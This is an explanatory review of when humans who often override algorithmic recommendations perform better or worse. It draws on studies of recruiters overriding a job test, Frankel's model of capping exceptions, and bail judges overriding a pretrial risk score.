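# Does Frequent Human Override of Algorithmic Recommendations Predict Better or Worse Performance?

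## What counts as an override and why its frequency can point either way

Many organisations use an algorithm to recommend a decision but leave the decision to a person. A recruiter sees an applicant's test score before making an offer, and a bail judge sees a risk score before choosing whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The person may follow the recommendation or override it, and some people override far more often than their colleagues. Because the software often keeps a record, override frequency looks like an easy way to measure how well they work.

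Override frequency alone does not show which of two recruiters will hire better workers. Suppose two recruiters at the same firm use the same test, and one goes against its ranking about once in every twenty chances, the other about once in five. The frequent overrider may notice things in interviews that the test cannot pick up, in which case the other recruiter is ignoring useful information. Or the frequent overrider may trust interview impressions too much, while the other is right to rely on a decent test. The two could also be equally good, and one of them happened to get more unusual applicants.

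### The terms and the three questions

An *override* is a decision by a person that differs from what the algorithm recommended or would have done by default. The *operator* is the person who can accept or overrule the recommendation, such as a recruiter, judge, merchant or doctor. An operator's *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override, over a stated period. *Adherence* is the share of recommendations that the operator follows. It equals one minus the override rate when each recommendation is either followed or overridden.

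Override frequency does not measure whether the overrides were right. *Override precision* does, by giving the share of an operator's overrides that fall on cases where the algorithm was wrong. A recruiter who overrides twenty times and is right fourteen times has a precision of 70%, whether there were forty chances to override or four thousand. The natural standard for judging overrides is the *algorithm-alone benchmark*, the result the organisation would have had if it had followed every recommendation unchanged.

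The question "does overriding work?" can mean three things. Do operators who override more often get worse results than their colleagues? Does the average override improve on what the algorithm would have done? Do people override where the algorithm is wrong, or at least more often there than elsewhere? These questions are easy to confuse, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another in the same workplace.

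### Why people override

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) study recruiters who filled low-skilled service jobs with the help of a test, and they model why a recruiter might override it. The recruiter in the model sees the test result and a private, noisy signal of the applicant's quality from the interview or résumé. The recruiter gives weight 1 − k to the applicant's value to the firm and weight k to something else, which may be a taste for people with a similar background or an honest misreading of the interview. Hoffman and colleagues prove that overrides become more frequent both as the private signal gets more precise and as this bias, k, increases. Bias lowers the quality of hires, whereas a recruiter with k = 0 overrides the test only on better information and makes better hires as a result. Two recruiters who both override the test 20% of the time can therefore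 differ widely in the quality of their hires.

*Private information* means facts about the case that the operator can see and the algorithm cannot. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe an example that Sun and colleagues found in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. An algorithm there chose a box size for each order but did not account for which items fold or squash. Packers could see which ones did, and sometimes used a smaller box. Other packers switched to a larger box, and Sun and colleagues suspected that they did so to save effort at the company's expense. A log that recorded only "different box" would count both kinds of override together.

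The packers with the larger boxes probably had no information that the algorithm lacked, but had a different goal. Different goals can lead to overrides even when the operator and the algorithm agree on every fact. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider a judge who gives weight c₁ to jailing someone who would have caused no trouble and weight c₂ to releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear. The judge does best by releasing a defendant whenever the probability of trouble is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first, the cut-off is 10%. A more lenient judge, who considers it only four times as bad, has a cut-off of 20% and will release defendants whose risk is between 10% and 20% when an algorithm using the 10% cut-off recommends jailing them. More of the people this judge releases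 will get into trouble, even though the judge and the algorithm estimate risk identically. For this reason, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compare bail judges with an algorithm at equal release rates, which leaves only the overrides that come from ranking defendants differently.

Some overriding has little to do with the case at hand. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention algorithm aversion, a general preference for relying on people over machines, which may come from inflated confidence in human performance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis suggesting that people's confidence in their first answer may influence their willingness to accept advice that conflicts with it. Someone who is merely sure of themselves will resist good and bad advice alike, so their override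 rate rises without any gain in precision.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret, because operators who rarely override may agree with the algorithm or may want to avoid the consequences of a wrong override. McLaughlin and Spiess add to their model a personal penalty, such as an audit or a public row, for operators who depart from the recommendation and turn out to be wrong. If the losses from the two kinds of error stay at one and nine, and a judge who releases against a "detain" recommendation bears an extra loss of ten when the defendant offends, the cut-off drops from 10% to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. A defendant whose risk the judge privately puts at 7% now stays in jail, and what the judge had learned about that person goes unused. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail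 cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with this kind of penalty.

### What the rate and the precision do to accuracy

For decisions with two options the arithmetic is short. Overriding a wrong recommendation always turns an error into a correct decision, and overriding a right one always does the reverse. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *r* the override rate and *q* the override precision. Overrides rescue a share *rq* of all decisions and spoil a share *r*(1 − *q*), which gives

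accuracy = *a* + *rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1).

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions into correct adherence, wrong adherence, correct overriding and wrong overriding. The final accuracy minus the algorithm's accuracy equals the share of decisions correctly overridden minus the share wrongly overridden.

Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time. An operator who overrides 10% of its recommendations with a precision of 70%, meaning that 70% of the overrides correct an error, reaches 84% accuracy. An operator who overrides 10% at random has a precision of 20%, the same as the algorithm's error rate, and accuracy falls to 74%. A third operator overrides 30% with a precision of 50%, which leaves accuracy at 80%. Whether overrides raise or lower accuracy depends on whether precision is above or below one half, and the override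 rate affects only the size of the change.

An operator between 20% and 50% does better than chance but still does harm, because a good algorithm leaves few errors to find. When *a* is 80%, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the operator must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one before the average override helps. When *a* is 90%, the requirement rises to more than nine times.

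Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, provide figures from real people. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model that was right, by design, on exactly 75% of the listings. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. Of those 30.5 points, 9.7 corrected wrong advice and 20.8 rejected right advice. That makes precision about 32% and accuracy 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9%. Blind overriding at the same rate would have given roughly 60%, so the participants did have some ability to tell good advice from bad, and they still finished eleven points below the advice itself. (The researchers left out professional dealers and appraisers, who might have done better.)

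The same experiment tested four versions of the display. With the simplest version, participants overrode 35.1% of the advice and got 61.8% of the prices right. With the most detailed, which added explanations and separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, they overrode 25.9% and got 66.9% right. Precision was similar, at 31% and 34% respectively. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the more detailed display made people agree more often without making them better at spotting errors. When precision stays at about a third whatever the override rate, accuracy falls as overrides become more frequent.

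But precision can differ between operators. If one operator overrides slightly more often than another, their accuracy differs by 2*q* − 1 for each extra override, plus 2*r* times the difference in *q*. The table uses invented pairs to compare the accuracy of a rare overrider (*r* = 5%) and a frequent one (*r* = 20%) who handle equal numbers of cases with an algorithm that is right 80% of the time.

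| Precision, rare / frequent | Accuracy, rare | Accuracy, frequent | Precision of the pair's overrides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 82% | 88% | 70% |
| 35% / 35% | 78.5% | 74% | 35% |
| 80% / 45% | 83% | 78% | 52% |
| 20% / 48% | 77% | 79.2% | 42.4% |

In the third row, the frequent overrider does worse than the rare one, but the average override helps a little, so a firm would do worse if it banned overrides. In the fourth row, the frequent overrider does better than the rare one, but both do worse than the algorithm, so the firm would gain from a ban. Whether frequent overriders outperform rare ones is therefore a separate question from whether the average override helps, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The third row's pattern seems natural where operators have similar knowledge, because anyone who corrects the most obvious errors first soon runs out of them.

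The override rate alone can establish only that an operator overrides too often to match the algorithm's accuracy. An algorithm with accuracy *a* is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases, and an operator can correct no more than that. Schoeffer and colleagues show that an operator whose adherence falls below 2*a* − 1 must do worse than the algorithm, however skilled the operator is. With *a* at 80%, that means an override rate above 40%. When overrides stay below this limit, accuracy can still vary widely. In their example, an algorithm gets seven of ten recommendations right and the operator overrides three. Accuracy can then range from 40%, if all three overrides change right recommendations, to 100%, if they change the three wrong ones.

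The formula assumes that all errors are equally bad. If instead a correct override gains *g* on average and a mistaken one loses *l*, the break-even precision is *l*/(*g* + *l*). When a correct override gains four times what a mistaken one loses, a precision of 20% is enough. The formula also assumes that rejecting a bad recommendation leads to a better choice, but with more than two options, an operator can choose something just as bad. Finally, it treats cases as separate, although today's decision can change tomorrow's situation, as in the treatment of a patient over several days. For such sequences, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from the algorithm can lead to results arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm and the practice it replaced. They also construct examples in which mixing the two beats either one alone.

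### How to count overrides

Some systems record when an operator clicks to reject a recommendation. In other cases, researchers have to infer overrides by comparing the recommendation with what happened, and the inference can be wrong. Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who received an offer. A recruiter who hired a middling applicant after every top-scoring one had declined would look, in their data, as if they had overruled the test.

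Decisions made before a recommendation appears can also distort override counts. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decisions in time-critical medical events, recommendations appeared at the end of a voiceover. Participants had already answered and moved on in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation due, and in 31 of the 102 with an incorrect one. Anyone who later compared answers with recommendations would count those decisions as adherence or override, even though the participants never saw the advice.

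Agreement is ambiguous even when the operator sees the advice. If a doctor would have ordered the scan anyway, a recommendation to order it changes nothing, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the advice. Laboratory researchers get around this by asking for an unaided answer, showing the advice, and looking only at cases where the two differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which re-analysed earlier experiments, used this method where the data allowed it and otherwise compared people who had advice with a control group who had none. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions do not start with an unaided judgement, and that asking for one may anchor people to it. Field data therefore usually measure disagreement with the recommendation, and an adherence rate of 95% could come from an operator who obeys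 the software or from one it has never influenced.

Measuring how often people override a recommendation requires counting their chances to do so as well as their overrides. A recruiter whose applicants all have top scores cannot go against the test, and ten overrides in a month are half of twenty chances but only 5% of two hundred. Hoffman and colleagues therefore divide each recruiter's exceptions by the maximum number possible given the applicants and vacancies.

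Overrides also differ in size. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) placed treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a grid of fluid volume and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. It classed each choice as mentioned by the AI, adjacent to a mentioned plan (at most one space away), or further off. When the advice was poor, choosing an adjacent plan helped to preserve the quality of the decision. A yes-or-no count would not have distinguished that small correction from a wholly different treatment. For numerical forecasts, Fildes and colleagues, whose work Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review, found that the effect of human adjustments on accuracy varied with the company and with the size and direction of the adjustments.

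Finally, workplace rules affect the override rate. In the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a pretrial services officer can recommend departing from the algorithm in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval. Officers do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. The judge then decides, and may depart from the algorithm in either direction. The same court therefore has two override rates, one for officers and one for judges, whose powers differ. Where overrides need approval, the rate also depends on the supervisor's judgement and on how many requests officers decide are not worth making. Rules that allow overrides in only one direction also limit which errors people can correct. For example, someone who can add detentions but not remove them cannot help a harmless defendant whom the algorithm recommends detaining.

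The tool's design also affects how often people override it. When Sun and colleagues changed Alibaba's recommendations for the orders that packers were likely to overrule, without changing the packers, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### What can mislead a comparison

Two hypothetical operators behave identically. Each catches half of the algorithm's wrong recommendations and mistakenly overrides 5% of its right ones. The first gets routine cases, in which the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and the second gets unusual ones, in which it is right 70% of the time. The first operator overrides 9.5% of recommendations and is right in 90.5% of cases. The second overrides 18.5% and is right in 81.5%. The second operator improves on the algorithm by 11.5 points and the first by half a point, but a manager who compared only their override rates and accuracy would see the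 frequent overrider doing nine points worse and might conclude that frequent overriding hurts performance.

The difference here is *case mix*, the kinds of cases an operator receives, which can raise or lower the override rate whatever the operator's skill. Statistical controls adjust for the part that researchers can observe. Hoffman and colleagues, for instance, worried that an unpleasant workplace might both attract recruiters with poor judgement and lose its workers quickly, which would link overrides to short job tenures even if the overrides did not cause them. They compared recruiters at the same location to remove this effect. But a location's top-scoring applicants can still be unusually weak in a given month, in ways that the recruiter notices and the data do not show.

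Measuring each operator against the algorithm-alone benchmark would solve most of the problem, but often nobody can observe that benchmark because of *selective outcomes*, meaning that a result exists only for the option the operator chose. A rejected applicant never builds up a record on the job. When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have missed a court date.

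Researchers cannot safely use released defendants to estimate what detained defendants would have done. If judges use private information to detain the more dangerous of the low-score defendants, the low-score defendants they release are safer than low-score defendants in general, and an algorithm judged on them will look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues tested how much the missing outcomes could matter by assuming first that no detained defendant would have caused trouble, then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

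Operators can keep overriding a machine at high rates without being stubborn, because they may never learn how accurate it is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker learns whether the machine was right only if they choose to act, for example by taking a biopsy. Under some conditions, even a perfectly rational decision maker never finds out how good the machine is, and goes on overruling it indefinitely with some probability.

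Overrides can also change the algorithm. If a manager cuts a recommended price, the software later learns from sales at the lower price, and its next recommendation will differ as a result. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Cohen, Chen, Miao and Wang in which early interventions create value by improving what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. Combining the two can outperform both the algorithm and the manager, provided that the manager's judgement differs enough to be informative and is not too biased. An early override that loses money on the day may therefore recover the loss later, and a comparison of that week's results would miss this. Early overrides also complicate the benchmark, because they have already influenced the recommendations against which researchers measure later ones.

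Randomly assigning cases to operators removes all but chance differences in case mix. It also helps with missing outcomes. When a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges release many whom the strict ones would have detained. Angelova and colleagues use this to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below a given risk score were released. They track how the rate changes from stricter to more lenient judges, then extend the trend to the point where everyone is released. This extrapolation depends on the shape of the trend. Random assignment also doesn't remove differences between the operators themselves. A judge who overrides often may be careless in other ways, so a correlation between override rate and results, even under random assignment, would not prove that the same judge would do better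 by overriding less.

An organisation can isolate the effect of overrides by letting operators enter them as usual and then blocking a random portion, as one retailer did with its merchants. The recommendation stands in the blocked cases, so the organisation can see how it performs on decisions that people wanted to change. The difference in results between blocked and unblocked cases is the effect of the average override, undistorted by case mix or missing outcomes, though operators who know that some overrides will be blocked may choose them less carefully. Testing whether frequent overriders do worse than rare ones requires a separate estimate for each operator, or at least each group of operators, and rare overriders supply very few cases for this.

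## Hiring managers who went against a job test

Hoffman and colleagues studied recruiters at 15 firms that bought a job test from the same company. Some recruiters went against the test far more often than others, and the people they hired left sooner. The researchers mainly examined whether recruiters who override more often get worse results than their colleagues, but they also made a smaller comparison that gives some evidence on whether the overrides were right.

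### The job and the test

All 15 firms were hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not reveal which, but they say it is similar to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Each worker had one main task and did it alone. Applicants took a 30- to 60-minute online test with questions about technical skills, personality and reasoning, plus simulations of parts of the job. The testing company had compared earlier workers' answers with their later performance, and it used the patterns it found to rate each applicant by colour: green for high potential, yellow for moderate and red for low. About 48% of applicants scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

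Recruiters saw the colour alongside what they had learned from the résumé and the interview. Their firms encouraged them to use it, and some had policies against hiring low scorers, but recruiters were still largely free to choose someone else. They generally did not supervise the people they hired.

Hoffman and colleagues judge hires mainly by how long they stayed. Among workers who left before the data ended, the median stay was only 99 days. The firms paid for several weeks of initial training, so early departures were expensive. Among those who left, workers rated green had stayed an average of 122 days, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92.

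The data cover about 174,000 people hired before the firms introduced the test and 91,319 hired afterwards by 445 recruiters. Because the firms introduced it at different locations at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could estimate its effect on tenure. With all their statistical controls, tenure rose by 0.23 log points, or about 26%. The test therefore contained useful information, and at least some recruiters used it even though they were free to ignore it.

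### Why worse hires point to bias

Hoffman and colleagues model applicants as either green or yellow. Greens are better on average, there are more greens than jobs, and the firm hires a fixed share of applicants. They call hiring a yellow ahead of a green an *exception*, meaning an override. Recruiters with better information or stronger bias make more exceptions because they give the colour less weight. More bias always lowers the quality of hires, but better information raises it when the recruiter is unbiased.

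Suppose Ana makes more exceptions than Ben and hires worse workers. If Ana were unbiased, she would make more exceptions only because she had better information than Ben, and she would then hire better workers than he does. Since she hires worse ones, she must be biased.

Ana may still have better information than Ben but lose the benefit of it by favouring people she likes. The firm should make her follow the test only if her bias harms her hiring more than her information improves it, and the argument does not establish that. Feedback might cure overconfidence but would probably do less about favouritism, so the right remedy also depends on the kind of bias.

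If frequent overriders had hired better workers, that would not have shown they were unbiased either, because a well-informed recruiter can have some bias and still outperform colleagues who know less.

### Counting exceptions

To measure exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues group applicants into pools. A pool contains everyone whom one recruiter was considering at one location in a given month, including people who had applied up to four months earlier and had not yet got a job. Within each pool they count how often someone with a worse colour got a job ahead of someone with a better one, and divide by the largest number possible:

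exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens and yellows not hired)] ÷ maximum possible.

Suppose a recruiter has five jobs to fill from ten greens and ten yellows, and hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows was hired ahead of the seven remaining greens, so there are 2 × 7 = 14 violations of the test's ranking. The maximum is 5 × 10 = 50, if the recruiter hires five yellows and no greens. The exception rate is therefore 14/50, or 28%. It would be 12% with one yellow hire and 48% with three. A recruiter who chose five applicants at random would average about 39%.

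Dividing by the maximum makes pools of different sizes comparable, but it can give very different choices the same rate. A recruiter with one vacancy gets a rate of 100% for picking the only yellow over 100 greens, and also for picking one of 100 yellows over a single green, although a random pick from the second pool would nearly always be a yellow. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also try dividing by the number of violations that random hiring would produce, which separates these two cases.

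The average pool had 260 applicants, and the mean exception rate across the 3,698 pools was 22%. About 86% of workers came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced, so most hiring tended to follow the test. Hoffman and colleagues then averaged each recruiter's rate across pools, giving more weight to pools with more hires. The standard deviation of these averages was about 10 percentage points, so some recruiters consistently made many more exceptions than others.

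### Frequent overriders' hires left sooner

Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location and adjusted for workers who had not yet left. They also controlled for the month of hiring, local unemployment, trends at each location, and the number of applicants and their mix of colour ratings on the test. With all these controls, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure. Completed jobs lasted 116 days on average after the test was introduced, so this is a difference of roughly a week. The estimate is only just statistically significant at the 5% level, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

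They also looked at how much each location gained from the test. They compared locations rather than recruiters because the records from before the test did not identify recruiters. At a location with an average exception rate, the test raised tenure by 0.23 log points, and each additional standard deviation of exceptions reduced that gain by 0.14 log points. This implies that the test lengthened tenure by about 46% at a location one standard deviation below the average exception rate and by about 10% at a location one standard deviation above it. One sentence in the 2017 working paper says the gains were larger at the locations with the most exceptions, but the paper's coefficients show that they were smaller there.

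Reds left sooner when their recruiter made many exceptions, while greens and yellows stayed about as long either way. The losses seem to have arisen because frequent overriders hired more low scorers and were worse at spotting which reds would last.

Recruiters with a higher exception rate did not hire more productive workers, so higher output did not make up for their hires' shorter tenure. Hoffman and colleagues checked this with records of output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires, from six firms. The estimated link between exception rate and output was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny gain. The workers with output records had stayed longer than average, so the check is weaker for people who left almost at once.

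### Whether the exceptions were mistakes

A recruiter who makes many exceptions may also be bad at choosing among applicants rated green. To tell whether the exceptions themselves did harm, we would want to know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but nobody can observe that for most of them. However, the same firm hired some applicants in a later month after passing them over for lower scorers, and Hoffman and colleagues compared them with the lower scorers hired first.

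Green applicants who were passed over and hired later stayed in the job about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them from the same pool, but this estimate is imprecise and compatible with no difference. The results for reds are clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer.

If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, the people they picked should have stayed longer than the people they passed over. The reds they picked left sooner, while the data don't show whether exceptions for yellows did harm. These results give a firm good reason to question hiring reds when better-scoring applicants are available, but much less reason to stop recruiters from preferring a yellow to a green.

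Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants with the same colour rating on the test and found no significant difference in how long they stayed, whether they started in the month they applied or one, two or three months later. The comparison tested another possible explanation, that the passed-over applicants had been unable to start earlier and that people who are harder to hire are better workers.

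A harder problem to dismiss is that the comparison includes only the passed-over applicants whom the firm eventually hired. If recruiters went back for the best of the people they had rejected, the comparison leaves out the weakest greens and so makes the exceptions look worse than they were.

### Objections to the inference

Nobody assigned exception rates to recruiters at random, so something else could explain why frequent overriders did worse. Even among recruiters at the same location, some may have made more exceptions because the green applicants happened to be weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues reply that the average recruiter hired from 18 pools, so bad months should largely cancel out. For their result to be spurious, some recruiters would have to keep getting weaker green applicants than colleagues at the same site whose applicants looked the same on paper. This could happen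 if, say, one recruiter always handled the night shift, but it is a much narrower concern than the original one.

Workers the test rated green stayed in the job longer than those rated yellow, and yellows stayed longer than reds, at locations with both high and low exception rates. This is evidence against the possibility that recruiters at some locations were right to ignore the test because it worked less well there.

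The data also don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after the greens had declined looks like an exception. Applicants who had found other work since applying would also count as passed over. If greens at some workplaces had better job options elsewhere, those workplaces would have more of these false exceptions and perhaps shorter tenures too.

Hoffman and colleagues controlled for local unemployment and then repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where a recruiter was less likely to run out of willing greens. These pools supplied 84% of hires. The link between exceptions and short tenure became stronger, with tenure about 11% shorter per standard deviation increase in exceptions. The size of the pools also makes false exceptions less likely to explain the link. A pool with the average number of applicants, share of greens and hiring rate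 would have had about 125 greens for 50 jobs, so around six in ten would have had to decline before the recruiter needed to hire anyone else. However, a pool with many greens on file could have had few who were still looking for work.

The result is more sensitive to how exceptions are counted. Besides dividing the number of exceptions by the number expected from random hiring, Hoffman and colleagues tried a points measure. It gave a recruiter two points for each green hired, one for each yellow and none for a red, and compared the total with either the best possible score or the score expected from random hiring. They describe the results as robust. With full controls, frequent overriders still did significantly worse under two of the three alternative measures. When points were compared with random hiring, the difference shrank to about 1.5% and was no longer significant. In the comparison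 of locations, one of the three estimates changed sign, but it was also insignificant. Together, the estimates suggest that frequent overriders did worse, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Hoffman and colleagues accept that studying low-skilled jobs limits how far their finding applies. Interviews may reveal more about candidates for complicated jobs than about candidates for data entry. They cite Li and Agha, who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other numerical measures missed. Managers who work alongside their hires can also learn from their hiring mistakes, which these recruiters had little chance to do. The 15 firms had chosen to buy the test, perhaps because they expected it to suit their hiring, so recruiters elsewhere might lose less by ignoring it.

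Finally, recruiters may override a test for reasons that tenure does not measure, such as fairness. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers how delegating selection affects both fairness and quality. It mentions a hiring tool that learned from the résumés of mostly male past hires and failed to correct for that bias. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on race, sex or age, so they could not tell whether the exceptions made hiring more or less fair.

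### When to cap exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a firm could limit how many exceptions each recruiter makes, rather than banning them or allowing any number. They cite the economist Alex Frankel for conditions under which such a cap is the best policy. His *Selecting Applicants* (2019) models a firm that has to hire a fixed share of a large number of applicants. The firm sees every test score, and the manager who chooses also has private information and some bias. The firm pays no bonus for good hires, so it can control only whom the manager may choose.

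Frankel arrives at a rule that sets a minimum average test score for the people hired and otherwise leaves the manager free to choose anyone. With a two-colour test and a fixed number of jobs, this rule caps the number of exceptions. For example, if each green counts as 1 and each yellow as 0, and five hires must average at least 0.6, the manager can hire up to two yellows and choose which ones.

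A biased manager wants to hire more low scorers than is good for the firm. Under the minimum, each low scorer hired uses up part of a limited allowance, so the manager has a reason to save it for the applicants who seem most worth hiring. Some of those will be people the manager merely likes, but others will be good workers whom the test underrated and a complete ban would exclude.

How strict the minimum should be depends on how far the firm can trust the manager's opinion. Suppose the manager rates one applicant a point higher than another with the same test score. When scores, private signals and biases all follow normal distributions, the firm should expect the preferred applicant to be better by

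η / (η + σ²)

of a point. Here η measures how much the manager's estimates of quality vary because of private information, among applicants with the same score, and σ² is the variance of the manager's bias. If the two are equal, the firm should count half of the manager's extra enthusiasm. The best minimum rises as the manager becomes more biased or less informed.

Frankel's conclusion that this rule is the best available requires that, among applicants with the same score, the ones the manager likes more are better on average. This holds, for example, when the manager's bias is normally distributed and unrelated to the private signal. It may not hold if a manager's strongest preferences mostly reflect favouritism. The firm might then do better by making the manager treat some applicants alike and choosing among them at random.

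The firm may also not know how biased or well informed a manager is. If it is unsure only about the bias, it should fix the average score in advance, because every manager would push the average down as far as the rule allowed. If it is unsure about the manager's information, allowing some flexibility can help. Under a further condition on how managers vary, a minimum average score is still the best rule, and managers who know little may choose to stay above it because they have few reasons to depart from the test.

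In the *Supplement to “Selecting Applicants”*, Frankel (2021) simulates how much a cap could add at a firm that hires a third of its applicants. On the simulation's scale of quality, random hiring scores 0 and perfect knowledge would score about 1.09. Following the test alone gives 0.488 and letting the manager decide freely gives 0.486, so a firm that compared only these two policies would conclude that the choice hardly mattered. Setting the best minimum for the average test score of the people hired gives 0.591. Frankel chose the numbers partly so that the best rule would clearly beat both extremes, so the gain is not a forecast for real firms. But the rule can also work in a small pool. With only 12 applicants and four jobs, a minimum that adjusts to the applicants' scores captures 72% of the possible improvement over following the test.

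The cap on exceptions is still theoretical. Frankel's model also assumes that managers learn about applicants without effort, so it leaves out the possibility that recruiters who are allowed few exceptions would stop interviewing carefully. This omission could matter more as screening models improve. In Frankel's model, managers should follow a more accurate test more closely, but recruiters may also pay less attention when they have a better model, as Dell'Acqua found in an experiment.

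Frankel also considers how a firm might set the limit from a manager's past hires, assuming the manager chose freely and didn't expect the firm to use those choices to set new rules. In the version of the model with normal distributions, the firm needs only the hires' average test score and their average quality on the job. Managers whose hires turned out better should generally get more freedom. If two managers' hires turned out equally well, the one whose hires had the *lower* average test score should get more freedom, because that manager found the same quality among people the test rated less highly. Overriding more often therefore counts in a manager's favour when results are equal. In the 15 firms, however, recruiters who overrode the test more often tended to have worse results.

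Managers who knew that the firm was tracking their records might change whom they hired, and it can take a long time to learn how well one manager's hires perform. Frankel therefore suggests that a firm could pool the records of many managers and adjust the minimum average until it finds the one that produces the best hires.

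## Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Recruiters who overrode the job test more often tended to make worse hires. Angelova and colleagues found no clear sign of a similar pattern among 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm and a few did better, but the two groups overrode it about equally often. The study's evidence on whether human discretion helped on average is much more precise than its comparison of frequent and rare overriders.

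Angelova and colleagues reported in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, the same share as in the study's 2022 and 2023 working-paper versions. The detailed figures come from the 2023 version.

### The court and the score

The study covers 37,855 bail decisions made between October 2016 and March 2020. In each, a judge either released the defendant or kept them in jail until trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. Their task was to release most people while keeping misconduct low.

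The algorithm gave points for facts such as age, criminal history, pending charges and probation, and turned them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court dates and one for the risk of new arrests. It recommended jail for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and release for the rest, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Because release recommendations were much more common, harsh overrides outnumbered lenient ones, 3,784 to 3,142. The judges did pay some attention to the advice, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

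Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing was a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. Most of the judges' private information therefore also came from the report, which described the charges in detail and gave the defendant's race, sex, address and phone number, along with any concerns a pretrial services officer had noted.

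The override count depends partly on whether defendants had money. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as detained if the judge set bail and they couldn't pay it. A judge who misjudged what a defendant could afford might therefore appear to have overridden a release recommendation on purpose. Angelova and colleagues followed earlier research in treating high bail as a decision to detain and low bail as a decision to release. Defendants' ability to pay also affects the count of lenient overrides, because 82% of them were releases on money bail.

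### Why each judge is compared at her own release rate

Among defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain, 71% caused no trouble. A judge could get a similar result by releasing high scorers at random, because most defendants cause no trouble whatever their score. Counting each of these releases as a correct override would therefore make judges look skilful even if they weren't. It would also confuse leniency with skill, since judges who release more high scorers would usually be credited with more correct overrides.

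Angelova and colleagues deal with this by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. They estimate how many would have got into trouble if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores, and the answer is about 13%. If 16% of the people this judge releases get into trouble, she has done three points worse than the algorithm. For each judge they calculate

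difference = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share.

A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, but releases more of them, gets a difference of zero. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants. If she released the 95% with the lowest scores, she would override about one recommendation in ten, and her difference would still be zero. The measure therefore shows how well a judge distinguishes riskier defendants from safer ones, but not what share of defendants the court should release.

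### How the study fills in the missing outcomes

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the second half of that formula has to be estimated. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

Angelova and colleagues look at the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. For each judge, they plot the share of these defendants she released against the misconduct rate among those she released. They draw a straight line through the 62 points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing, to estimate a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the whole group.

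They repeat this for nine cut-offs on a more detailed version of the new-arrest score. The estimated misconduct rate would be 11.5% if the court released only the 69% of defendants with the lowest scores, and 14.7% if it released everyone. They join the nine estimates to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate in between, which they can compare with each judge's actual record.

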